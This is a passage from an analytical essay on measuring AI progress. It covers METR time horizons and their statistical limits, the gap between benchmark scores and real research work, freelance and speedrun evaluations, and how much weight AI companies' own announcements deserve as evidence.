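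### Why horizons can grow without limit

A percentage score has to stop at 100%, but a time horizon has no ceiling. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) shows how one can turn into the other. Suppose a task consists of *n* independent steps, the model gets each one wrong with probability *ε*, and a single mistake ruins the task. Its chance of finishing is (1 − *ε*)ⁿ. Setting that to 50% and solving for *n* gives approximately

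*n* = 0.69 / *ε*

If one wrong step fails a task, a model that gets 1% of steps wrong can finish 69-step tasks half the time, while one that gets 0.1% wrong can finish 693-step tasks. This improvement would raise the score on a test of single steps from 99% to 99.9%, but it would make the time horizon ten times longer. Error rates typically fall as a power law with the amount of computing used for training, so if that amount grows exponentially, error rates should shrink exponentially and time horizons should grow exponentially.

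This is a good reason to expect an exponential trend, but real tasks don't quite fit the simple formula, in which the 50% horizon is always about 3.1 times the 80% horizon. By that ratio, Claude Opus 4.5's 80% horizon would have been 93 minutes, but METR measured 27. METR's results for GPT-5 suggest why. Tasks of the same length vary greatly in difficulty, so a model may fail some short tasks every time and still succeed at some very long ones. Models can also notice and fix their mistakes, which the formula assumes they can't do.

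Both descriptions of the progress are correct, and they suit different purposes. Ten times fewer mistakes per step may be a small convenience to someone who checks each step anyway, but it could turn a useless model into a useful one for someone who wants to leave it alone with a long project.

### The long tasks run out

According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the tasks used for its first time-horizon estimates mostly took people eight hours or less. That was long enough when the best models could handle hour-long tasks. For Time Horizon 1.1, its January 2026 update, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. This raised the total from 170 to 228 and the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31.

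The larger collection of tasks made the newest estimates more precise. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon rose a little, to 5 hours 20 minutes, and the upper end of its margin of error fell from about 21 hours to 12. But METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks and used estimates for the others. It also acknowledged that the collection still had relatively few tasks that the latest models couldn't do.

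METR then put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, twice that of GPT-5.2, released only two months earlier. But Lee (2026) pointed out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the margin of error ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR's David Rein warned on Twitter, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

| Model | 50% horizon | Margin of error | Upper end divided by lower end |
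|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | 4.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes | 3.3 |
| o3 | 2 hours | 74 to 201 minutes | 2.7 |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours | 13 |

To estimate a model's 50% horizon, the task length at which it fails half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than that. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the collection, so few remained that could show where its ability ended. Success rates also fall gradually as tasks get longer, so a small error in the measured rate can change the estimate a lot. Suppose a model succeeds at 60% of 30-hour tasks, and its success rate falls as gradually as Opus 4.5's. Its 50% horizon would be 60 hours. If its true success rate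 were 55%, the horizon would be 42 hours, and at 65% it would be 87 hours.

METR can't measure success rates on long tasks anywhere near that precisely. If a model can do about half of all such tasks, its success rate on METR's 31 would typically differ from that by about 9 percentage points by chance. Repeating the runs doesn't help much, because a model tends to get the same result whenever it repeats a task. Nguyen and Fithian found that all of a model's runs at a task had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent.

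The 80% horizon was still usable after METR's warning in May about horizons above 16 hours. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reads it as about 4 hours for Mythos, and METR has many more tasks of that length. But METR's page went on to list Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models with no time horizon.

People then began to infer horizons from other measures. By one rule of thumb that Naam cites, the 80% horizon doubles with every five points on the ECI. If the best models gain 14 points a year, as the reasoning models that Epoch AI tracks have, their horizons should double about every four months. That is close to METR's trend, so the rule works fairly well on average. This agreement doesn't show whether the rule still holds for models that METR can no longer measure, which are the ones people most want to use it for.

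METR could keep adding longer tasks, but the cost rises with their length. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* reports that GPQA's cost of about $100,000 shocked many academics in 2024. Four human attempts at each of 30 month-long tasks would take about 19,000 hours, or nearly ten working years. If time horizons kept doubling every four months, models would get from 16-hour tasks to month-long ones in just over a year.

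In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR employee writes that the evaluation team might struggle to create software tasks, similar to its existing ones, that could measure models through the end of 2026. AI agents had already written a web browser and a C compiler, projects that would take a person weeks or months. The results were imperfect, but much better than the agents' measured time horizons suggested.

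### What is an hour of human work worth?

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's chart provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of knowledge workers. One of his reasons is that METR's tasks are unrealistic. A program has to be able to score them, there is nobody to cooperate or compete with, resources are rarely scarce, and few mistakes have serious consequences.

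METR agrees with Witkin about the tasks, and Witkin took this list from METR's own paper. METR also found that models did worse on messier tasks, and that their results dropped substantially when evaluators judged the work as a whole and not just by automatic tests. METR says it found similar exponential trends in other kinds of work, though with longer or shorter horizons. That supports its estimate of how fast the horizons are growing more than its estimate of how long they are. But when METR tried the method on tasks about understanding videos, the time humans needed was a poor guide to what models could do.

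Witkin also objects that the human times come from a very small and biased sample of METR's peers. METR describes its contractors as skilled professionals, most of whom attended one of the world's top 100 universities. Those credentials show competence but don't make the contractors typical. They were also new to each task, so METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who knows the project or the field may be much faster, up to ten times according to an estimate Naam mentions.

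In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis while treating the human times as uncertain, and found that this affected the horizons more than their doubling time. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3, up or down. Accounting for failed human attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version.

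That stability makes sense because if everyone METR hired took twice as long as the relevant workers, every horizon would be twice too long but the doubling time would be the same. Witkin's objection to the sample is therefore a strong one against quoting a 12-hour horizon as a fact about the workplace, but it matters much less for measuring growth. The growth estimate would be wrong, though, if the error changed with task length. For instance, METR may have given its hardest tasks to its best programmers, which would make the long tasks look too short and mean that horizons grew faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data from METR.

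Technical choices also affect the estimates for individual models. When METR switched to new testing software, the estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the old tasks rose from 122 minutes to 164, while o3's fell from 94 to 78. Much of that change is random variation between runs, and no estimate moved outside its margin of error. In March METR also corrected a curve-fitting mistake.

Nguyen and Fithian's criticism is more fundamental because it concerns the measure itself. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty, but they found that difficulty stays roughly flat for tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes. Their version estimates the relationship from the data and predicted results on unseen tasks better. The correction matters most for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes and makes almost no difference for the strongest ones.

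It could matter again beyond 30 hours, where METR's tasks end. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why difficulty should keep rising steadily with length. METR tries to choose tasks that people can't split into independent pieces, so it wouldn't count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task. But a large software project may still contain a lot of routine work, and a model that can manage a week of it might not need to be much better to manage two months. The browser and the compiler suggest that difficulty may level off in this way. If it does, a modest improvement in ability could raise horizons sharply, and the chart would show an acceleration caused more by the tasks than by the models.

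### Tasks that need judgement

METR's next attempt, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), presented new tests of public models on November 20, 2026, covering skills that matter for AI research. The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially. But the lengths of the added tasks are estimates, so the longer part of the scale depends more on guesswork.

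The models did worse on the open-ended tests. In one, METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its own researchers judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. In another, the models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long criticised AI benchmarks, welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised by the results.

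These results show how good models' judgement is, not how fast it is improving. They are compatible with TasteVal's evidence that research taste is improving quickly, since a model can improve fast and still be worse than an expert. But a test that every model fails can't show how fast models are improving, just as a saturated test can't. If METR's researchers had scored a hundred useless designs from last year's models and a hundred slightly better but still useless designs from this year's, they would have counted no useful designs either time.

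A finer scale would help, though people would have to apply it. A program can score a thousand coding runs unattended, but an expert has to read each proposed evaluation and decide whether it would work. Experts also disagree, and none of them can grade reliably once the models' judgement is better than their own.

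## Do gains on benchmarks appear in real work?

Most benchmark tasks are self-contained, and a program marks the results. Lee points out that tasks at work depend on other tasks and other people, that the goal may change halfway through, and that colleagues can disagree about whether the result is any good. A model could therefore improve quickly on benchmarks and more slowly, or hardly at all, at someone's job.

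Automatic marking can mislead even when the task comes from real work. SWE-bench asks models to fix bugs in open-source software and accepts any fix that passes the project's tests. METR reported in March 2026 that the people who run such projects would reject many of the passing fixes. Gemini 4 Argon did very well on benchmarks when Google introduced it, but some Google employees found its programming uneven, for example when it built websites and apps, according to iDNES.cz's *Gemini 4 míří k uživatelům. Uvnitř Googlu ale budí pochybnosti a rozpaky*, which relays a Bloomberg report.

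### Research without an answer key

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) argues that there is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks, where answers are easy to check, and on open-ended ones. The argument rests partly on an experiment by Kapoor, Narayanan and others, reported in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. They asked the researchers behind two unpublished AI papers to write down their main research questions, then gave the questions to AI agents, which are models that can use a computer and work through many steps unaided. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing, and they couldn't look up the answers because nobody had published them. The researchers behind the original papers reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both.

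The researchers spent over a hundred hours reading the agents' logs. The agents proposed some research directions that impressed the reviewers, but soon dropped them after trying them on poor or synthetic data. They abandoned their most ambitious goals within the first day. AI reviewers that the agents consulted raised many of the problems that the human experts later found, and the agents responded by adding caveats to their papers. Both agents stopped with more than half of their budget for AI use unspent.

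Two papers are a tiny sample. The reviewers knew an AI had written them, and may have preferred their own approach. The researchers mention both problems, and add that their own well-known position in the debate could have influenced the work. Two rejections at one date also can't show that a gap is growing. For that, the researchers would have to repeat the test with newer models, which they plan to do.

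If the gap is real, it limits how much AI can speed up research as a whole. Suppose AI makes half of the work in a project 100 times faster and doesn't help with the other half. The project then takes 50.5% of the original time, so it goes a little less than twice as fast. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law.

### Slower, but it felt faster

The most direct way to find out whether AI helps people at work is to let them use it for some tasks and not others, and time them. METR did this in early 2025 with 16 experienced programmers. The programmers listed 246 tasks from large open-source projects that most of them had worked on for years, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. When they could use AI, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's models at the time.

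Before they started, the programmers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%. Afterwards, they believed AI had cut it by 20%. In fact, they had taken 19% longer on the tasks where they could use AI.

These tools are long out of date, and the 19% figure doesn't measure the effect of current ones. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a follow-up trial in which newer tools sped programmers up, but METR considers the size of the effect unreliable. Some programmers declined to take part, or left tasks out of the trial, because they expected AI to help and didn't want to risk having to work without it.

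For example, say a programmer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI. AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the rest, so the total falls from 20 hours to 15, a saving of 25%. If the programmer keeps four of the five tasks that AI speeds up out of the trial, the remaining six take 11 hours instead of 12, and the measured saving is 8%. People will want to withhold more tasks as AI becomes more useful.

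Many programmers had also begun to run several agents at once. If someone finishes three tasks in parallel in two hours, a trial that times each task separately would count two hours for each and miss most of that gain.

In early 2026 METR also surveyed 349 programmers, researchers, academics and founders, and published the results in May. It asked separately about speed (how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI) and value (how much more useful work respondents got done with it). The two can differ a lot. A researcher might build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a day, but this adds little value if the dashboard hardly matters to the project. The median respondent reported a threefold gain in speed. The median gain in value ranged from 1.4-fold to twofold across the three questions METR asked about it.

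METR expected two of the value questions to get similar answers, but they didn't, which suggests that people find such questions hard. The respondents were also far from a random sample, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could look at the public work of two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated. METR's own employees reported smaller gains than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial or because AI helps less with the work they do.

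The respondents also estimated, looking back, that in March 2025 AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable as it would have been without it. At about that time, programmers in METR's first trial were working more slowly with AI. The two groups did different work, so the results don't contradict each other, but people's memory of a gain is weak evidence that they had one.

People who use a new technology know a lot about their own work but can still be wrong about whether the technology helps them. Programmers, for example, see how quickly the code appears but may not add up the time they spend waiting for it, reading it and correcting it. METR notes that surveys have generally found larger gains than experiments, but the only study it knows of that both asked and timed the same people is its own trial with 16 programmers.

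Self-reports might still be useful for measuring change. If people always overstate AI's value by the same factor, the proportional rise from 1.3 in March 2025 to 2 in March 2026 would be right even though both figures were too high. But the factor may change, since people who have heard for a year that AI is improving quickly may remember more improvement than there was.

### What OpenAI's agents get done

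In the autumn of 2026, two AI companies published figures on how often agents succeed at the tasks their own staff give them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on September 6, covered January to July. OpenAI used an AI agent to classify researchers' sessions with coding agents. It grouped the tasks by an estimate of how long a person would have needed, without timing anyone doing them. The results exclude sessions with uncertain outcomes.

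A person intervened at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. OpenAI's November update, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), gives the rates at which agents complete tasks on their own. From March to October, these rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

Success rates varied widely with the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 35% of those that involved launching them and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. The divide between verifiable and open-ended work doesn't fully explain this pattern, because people can test whether code runs correctly and how fast. The kinds of task may differ in length, which would explain part of it. The classifier may also be more likely to label a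 plausible report as a success than code that has to work.

An agent that fails more than half the time can still be worth using. Suppose a task would take a researcher three hours and the agent has a 46% chance of doing it. Each attempt saves 83 minutes on average, minus the time the researcher spends describing the task and checking the result. If that takes 20 minutes, using the agent saves about an hour. If it takes 90 minutes, the researcher loses seven minutes. Checking can be slow because work that looks finished may contain mistakes that people have to correct, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

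OpenAI's researchers evidently think the agents are worth it. By October the median researcher was using $2,400 worth a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Asked what they would trade to keep the agents for three months, the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power. (OpenAI's staff don't pay those prices themselves, and the trade was hypothetical.)

Google DeepMind published similar figures with Gemini 4 Argon in October, but they cover only a single period, so they can't show a trend. Headings in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) also describe some parts of AI research as becoming automated while humans remain involved.

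### Sixteen minutes or nine hours?

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam uses these figures to argue that the best-known charts of AI progress are badly misleading about real work. He estimates that agents reach an 80% success rate only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on benchmarks are roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which is 33 and 41 times as long.

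Those longer horizons are estimates based on ECI scores, not METR measurements. They rely on the rule of thumb that five points double the 80% horizon, which may not hold for the newest models. But the longest 80% horizon that Naam reads off METR's own chart, four hours for Claude Mythos Preview, is still 15 times his figure for OpenAI.

One objection is that the benchmark and real-work estimates measure human time differently. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) explains that METR's times are for people new to each task. An OpenAI researcher who wrote half of the code in question might be much faster. Naam acknowledges that this could account for a factor of up to ten, but replies that his gaps are much larger. He is right, but dividing them by ten leaves gaps of only 3.3 times for OpenAI and 4.1 times for Google. If horizons double every four months, benchmarks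 would then be about seven or eight months ahead of real work, instead of about 20.

Whether to divide by ten depends on whose time OpenAI's classifier estimates. The objection applies in full if the estimate is for a researcher who already knows the project, but hardly at all if it is for any competent programmer. OpenAI says only that the figure is the time "a human" would take.

On a benchmark, the person and the model generally get the same instructions, but a researcher at a company also knows things that nobody has written down. An agent that fails because it doesn't know them still hasn't done the work, so this part of the gap between benchmark and workplace performance is real.

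Some requests are also ambiguous or impossible, and sometimes the agent's tools break. No model could reach 80% on a set of tasks if a quarter of them were impossible. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for this and says the remaining uncertainty doesn't change his conclusions much, but the 80% horizon is very sensitive to the share of hopeless requests. If 10% are hopeless, an agent needs to succeed at 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. If 15% are hopeless, it needs 94%. On a success curve as gradual as the one METR measured for Claude Opus 4.5, the 80% horizon would be about three times shorter in the first case than with no hopeless requests, and about 11 times shorter in the second. An error of five percentage points in the adjustment could therefore change the estimated horizon more than threefold.

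The tasks that researchers delegate aren't a random sample of their work, either. They probably don't ask an agent to do things they are sure it can't, so its success rate on all their work would be lower than 46%, and the real gap would be larger than in Naam's figures.

Changes in which tasks researchers give an agent can distort the trend in its success rate in either direction. Researchers may learn which tasks suit the agent, which would raise its success rate even if the model stayed the same, or they may give it harder tasks as they come to trust it, which would lower the rate. OpenAI's *how agents are transforming work* shows that between December 2025 and May 2026 a growing share of individual users asked for work that would take a person more than an hour. Comparing tasks of the same length removes part of this problem, but they can still differ in difficulty.

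Suppose that in March 80% of the three-hour tasks that researchers delegate are easy, and the agent succeeds at 40% of the easy tasks and 5% of the hard ones. Its overall success rate is 33%. By October it succeeds at 70% of the easy tasks and 30% of the hard ones, but only 40% of the tasks are easy, so its overall rate is 46%. With the March mix, the October rate would have been 62%, a gain of 29 percentage points instead of 13. OpenAI warned that changes in the mix may have affected its figures, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), but the published rates don't show by how much or in which direction.

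Naam has good evidence that a researcher can't hand over nine-hour jobs and expect four out of five to be finished, but the factor of 33 is much less certain.

### Freelance projects and a speed contest

The Remote Labor Index avoids some of these problems by using work that somebody paid for. Mazeika and colleagues, who introduced it in October 2025, collected 240 projects that freelancers had completed, including animations, architectural drawings, video games and data analysis. Half of the projects had taken the freelancer more than 11 hours. An AI agent gets the same brief and files, and people judge whether its work is at least as good as the freelancer's.

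The best agent managed this on 2.5% of the projects in October 2025. On November 9, 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. That is a 16-fold rise in about a year on work that only people can grade.

These projects still resemble benchmark tasks in some ways. A client had decided what was needed and written it down, and the agent doesn't have to discuss changes or work in a team. The score can also rise suddenly when agents gain one skill that many projects need, such as producing 3D files that open properly. But the rise is hard to reconcile with the idea that models improve only where a computer can check the answer.

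In July 2026 METR proposed a measure called the *expenditure horizon* for open-ended work, where spending more should keep improving the results. It is the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than the person on smaller budgets and less on larger ones.

METR studied the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. Contestants had cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes. Two of the most active contestants told METR that a 1% improvement took about 16 hours of work, including time spent on ideas that failed. At $150 an hour, that comes to roughly $2,500.

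METR then had six models start from a record set in March 2026, with about $10,000 each to spend on AI use and experiments. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. GPT-5.5 improved the record by about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. The models' expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300.

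At the top of that range, the agent and the person would each have improved performance by about 1.3%. With the full $10,000, the person would have reached about 4%, while the best agent stopped at 1.5%. Agents seem to find the improvements within their reach fairly cheaply and then get stuck. METR concluded that agents working alone didn't dramatically speed up progress on this problem, though they might still help a person a great deal.

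Most of the money went on experiments, which the agents probably ran wastefully, but METR doubts that running them more efficiently would have led to larger improvements. The estimate of human costs is rough, and newer models such as Claude Fable 5.2 might do much better. The result is interesting partly because anyone with the right hardware can verify an improvement by timing a training run. Improvements were still hard to find because people had already found the easy ones.

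### A lower level, a slower rate or both?

Naam claims that AI does worse at real work than on benchmarks and that the gap is widening. He finds that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check at other levels of reliability. The following table comes from fitting METR's curve to the March and October rates, treating the two groups of tasks as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long, the geometric midpoints of their ranges.

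| Success rate | Task length in March | Task length in October | Growth in seven months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 1.6 hours | 5.7 hours | 3.6-fold |
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6-fold |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold |

*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that OpenAI's models have been gaining 16.4 points a year on the company's internal version of the ECI. By the five-point rule, their horizons should have grown about 3.8-fold in seven months. The length of task that agents complete about a third of the time grew almost that fast, the length they complete half the time grew somewhat more slowly, and the length they complete reliably hardly grew.

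On METR's benchmark, by contrast, the 50% and 80% horizons have lengthened at similar rates, as Witkin notes. The difference could come from a change in what researchers delegate, or from ambiguous requests and broken tools, which cause failures on short tasks that a better model can't always prevent. The 80% row is also the least certain, because it extends the curve to tasks much shorter than those used to fit it, although it agrees with what Naam found.

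The other measures are less informative about the rate. METR's trials went from a slowdown to a speed-up of unknown size, and the expenditure horizon went from nothing to a few thousand dollars. Neither change is enough to calculate a growth rate. The Remote Labor Index rose very quickly, but it started so low that a steady improvement in ability could have produced much of the jump.

The evidence that AI performs worse in real work than on benchmarks is therefore strong. It comes from several kinds of work and would hold even if the objections removed most of Naam's 33-fold gap. The evidence that AI also improves more slowly in real work is limited mainly to reliability at one company over less than a year. Agents there became much more likely to finish a long task, but the length of task that a researcher could safely leave to them barely changed.

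## How much is an AI company's own announcement worth as evidence?

OpenAI itself publishes the figures on how often its agents finish their tasks, and most of what the public knows about AI's effect on AI research also comes from AI companies. Such figures are often the only direct evidence, but the companies that publish them have a lot to gain or lose from what they report.

An AI company's announcement is evidence for a claim to the extent that the company would have been less likely to make the announcement if the claim were false. If the company would have said the same thing either way, the announcement isn't evidence for the claim, even if it is true.

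### What an announcement adds

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that a company is making unusually rapid progress, and the company then announces that it is. Suppose also that the company would make this announcement with probability 0.9 if it were true, and with probability 0.6 if it were false, perhaps because its managers believe their own hopeful figures. Out of 100 such companies, 30 would be making rapid progress, and 27 of those would announce it. Of the other 70, 42 would make the same announcement. Only 27 of the 69 announcements would be true, so the reader's estimate should rise from 30% to 39%.

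Statisticians call the ratio of the two probabilities, here 0.9 to 0.6, the likelihood ratio. It is only 1.5, which is why the announcement changes the estimate so little. The table shows how the same 30% estimate changes in other cases, assuming that an outside check confirms 80% of true claims and 10% of false ones.

| What the reader learns | Probability if progress is rapid | Probability if it isn't | The 30% becomes |
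|---|---|---|---|
| The company announces rapid progress | 0.9 | 0.6 | 39% |
| The company makes no such announcement | 0.1 | 0.4 | 10% |
| The company admits that its progress is ordinary | 0.02 | 0.2 | 4% |
| It announces rapid progress, and a check confirms it | 0.72 | 0.06 | 84% |
| It announces rapid progress, and a check fails to confirm it | 0.18 | 0.54 | 13% |

When a company readily boasts about its progress, its silence is more informative than its boasts. An admission that its progress has been ordinary is even stronger evidence, because the admission could drive investors away and the company would rarely make it without good reason.

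The outside check helps a great deal only if it is independent. If the checkers had to rely on data the company chose, they might confirm half the false claims instead of a tenth, and the 84% would drop to 51%. A second executive who repeats the first one's claim adds almost no evidence, since both probably got it from the same internal figures.

A claim that is easy to check is better evidence even before anyone checks it, because companies consider the risk of being caught. If anyone could refute a false claim within a day, the company might make it with probability 0.1 instead of 0.6, and the announcement alone would raise the reader's estimate from 30% to 79%.

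### A proof that a computer can check

On November 20, 2026, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Claude, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, after several independent checks, the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician outside Anthropic, also confirmed it by computer in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

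When a company announces a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that has been checked in Lean, its financial interest hardly matters, because a wrong proof has almost no chance of passing. If a wrong proof has one chance in a million of passing, a reader who first gave the announcement one chance in a thousand of being true should be 99.9% sure after the check. People still have to confirm that the theorem stated in Lean is the Riemann hypothesis, but that takes much less time than reading the proof.

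Lean can't check who did the work, though. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Outsiders have to take that account on trust. A single proof also doesn't show how often Claude fails at such problems. Claude's share of the work and its failure rate both matter for judging how fast AI is improving.

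### Scores that depend on how the company runs the test

Benchmark scores are easier to check than most claims, at least once the model is public, but a company makes several choices before it has a score to publish. It decides how much computing power the model may use on each question, whether the model may use tools, and how many attempts it gets. A model that solves a problem 30% of the time has a 76% chance of solving it at least once in four independent attempts, so a company can report either figure without lying.

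In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its model o3 had solved over 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. When OpenAI released o3 the following April, Epoch AI, which had created the benchmark, tested it and got about 10%. OpenAI had tested a different version of the model and used much more computing power for its best result, and Epoch AI used an updated set of problems. Both scores may have been correct, but customers could only buy the model that scored about 10%.

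In another case, the outside result agreed with the company's announcement. Google announced in October 2026 that Gemini 4 Argon ranked first on the Vals Index, which tests models on work in areas such as finance, coding and law and weights each area by its share of the American economy. Hindustan Times' *Google takes aim in frontier AI race as Gemini 4 Argon leads* reports a score of 68.9%. The Stochastic Parrot's *Argon's Post Never Says Astra, Opus or Fable in Text* (2026), an audit by a machine-run news site, found that this was the only headline claim with an outside check and that the check confirmed it. Argon scored 1.9 points higher than a model that Google had left off its chart.

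The rest of Google's launch table is harder to judge. Argon had the highest score in 13 of the 19 rows, tied for first in one and was behind in five, and Google ran Argon's test itself in ten of them. The five losses suggest that Google wasn't trying to mislead, but it could still have left out tests on which Argon did worse. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Zvi Mowshowitz similarly complains that Google's safety report switches between older Gemini models for comparison so that Argon always wins.

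Outside testers have to choose tests too. Google's next release, Gemini 4 Carbon, took first place on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index with a score of 59, one point more than Claude Opus 5.5 and two more than GPT-6 Astra, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026). A day earlier, Artificial Analysis had made the biggest change to its method since the index began. Hospodářské noviny's *Google má opět nejlepší AI na světě* reports that the new version includes many secret and deliberately ambiguous tasks, which suit expensive American models, and that Chinese models' scores fell by tens of percent overnight. Those models had not become worse. The firm may well have improved its index, but a one-point lead depends on decisions that other reasonable testers would have made differently.

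A company can also hold a model back until it beats the competition, and its claim to have "the best model in the world" may be true for only a few weeks. A series of scores from the same test under the same conditions is more useful for tracking the pace of progress than a company's claim to be ahead of its rivals.

### What share of the code does AI write?

Claims about productivity inside a company are the hardest to check, because outsiders can't rerun the company's year without AI. In April 2026 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 25% in 2024, and that one complicated code migration had gone six times faster than was possible a year earlier. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026) calls such time comparisons pretty much impossible to fact-check.

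The share of code is also less informative than it sounds. Google DeepMind's safety report from October contains three versions of it. AI wrote over 75% of the laboratory's production code. AI involvement reached roughly 75% in 91% of code changes in September, up from 44% in April, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Agents handled only 11.9% of code changes entirely on their own, up from 7.5% in April. Someone could use these figures to argue that AI has nearly taken over programming at DeepMind, or that it has barely started to work alone. Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google* reports that Pichai said in October the 75% figure had become "meaningless" because AI now influences every part of the code that Google's engineers touch.

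Anthropic has published more detailed claims than Google, mainly in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). As of May, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI.

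The article uses two baselines for the eightfold rise. One passage compares 2026 with 2024, and another compares it with the whole period from 2021 to 2025. Output per person was flat until 2024 and began to climb in 2025, so the second baseline would be higher, and an eightfold rise from it would be a larger increase.

Anthropic also calls its own eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain" and expects that the true gain in March was somewhat less than fourfold. In another test, Claude chose a better next step than a human researcher in 64% of cases where the researcher had gone off course, but in only about 20% of cases where the researcher had chosen well, according to a footnote. These admissions are more credible than the headline figures because they work against the article's purpose, which is to persuade people that AI is speeding up AI research.

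### From eight times the code to two and a half times the research

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to work out how much more research an Anthropic employee gets done if the eightfold figure is right. He used a formula that economists call a Cobb-Douglas production function:

*Y* = *C*^*β* × *N*^(1 − *β*)

*Y* is the value of a researcher's output, *C* is the amount of code, *N* is the amount of other work (thinking, planning experiments, meetings, writing), and *β* is the share of time spent coding before AI. Kwa assumed that *β* was one half and that AI helped only with code. If *C* grows eightfold and *N* stays the same, *Y* grows by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.83.

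That formula makes an assumption about how well code can substitute for other work, but Kwa found that changing it makes surprisingly little difference to the gain. If more code is of fairly little use without more ideas, sensible researchers will spend less time on code, perhaps 17% instead of 50%. They can then produce eight times as much code only if AI has made each hour of coding about 23 times as productive. That frees so much time for other work that they still get 2.75 times as much done. If code is instead a very good substitute for other work, they will spend 95% of their time on it. AI then needs to make coding only 4.2 times as productive to explain the same amount of code, and they get 3.07 times as much done.

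The share of time spent on code matters much more. The first formula gives a factor of 1.9 if that share was 30% before AI instead of 50%, and a factor of 4.3 if it was 70%. Kwa acknowledges substantial uncertainty about this share and says a more thorough analysis should vary it.

The calculation also assumes that an average new line of code is as useful as an average old one. Kwa gives three reasons why it may not be:

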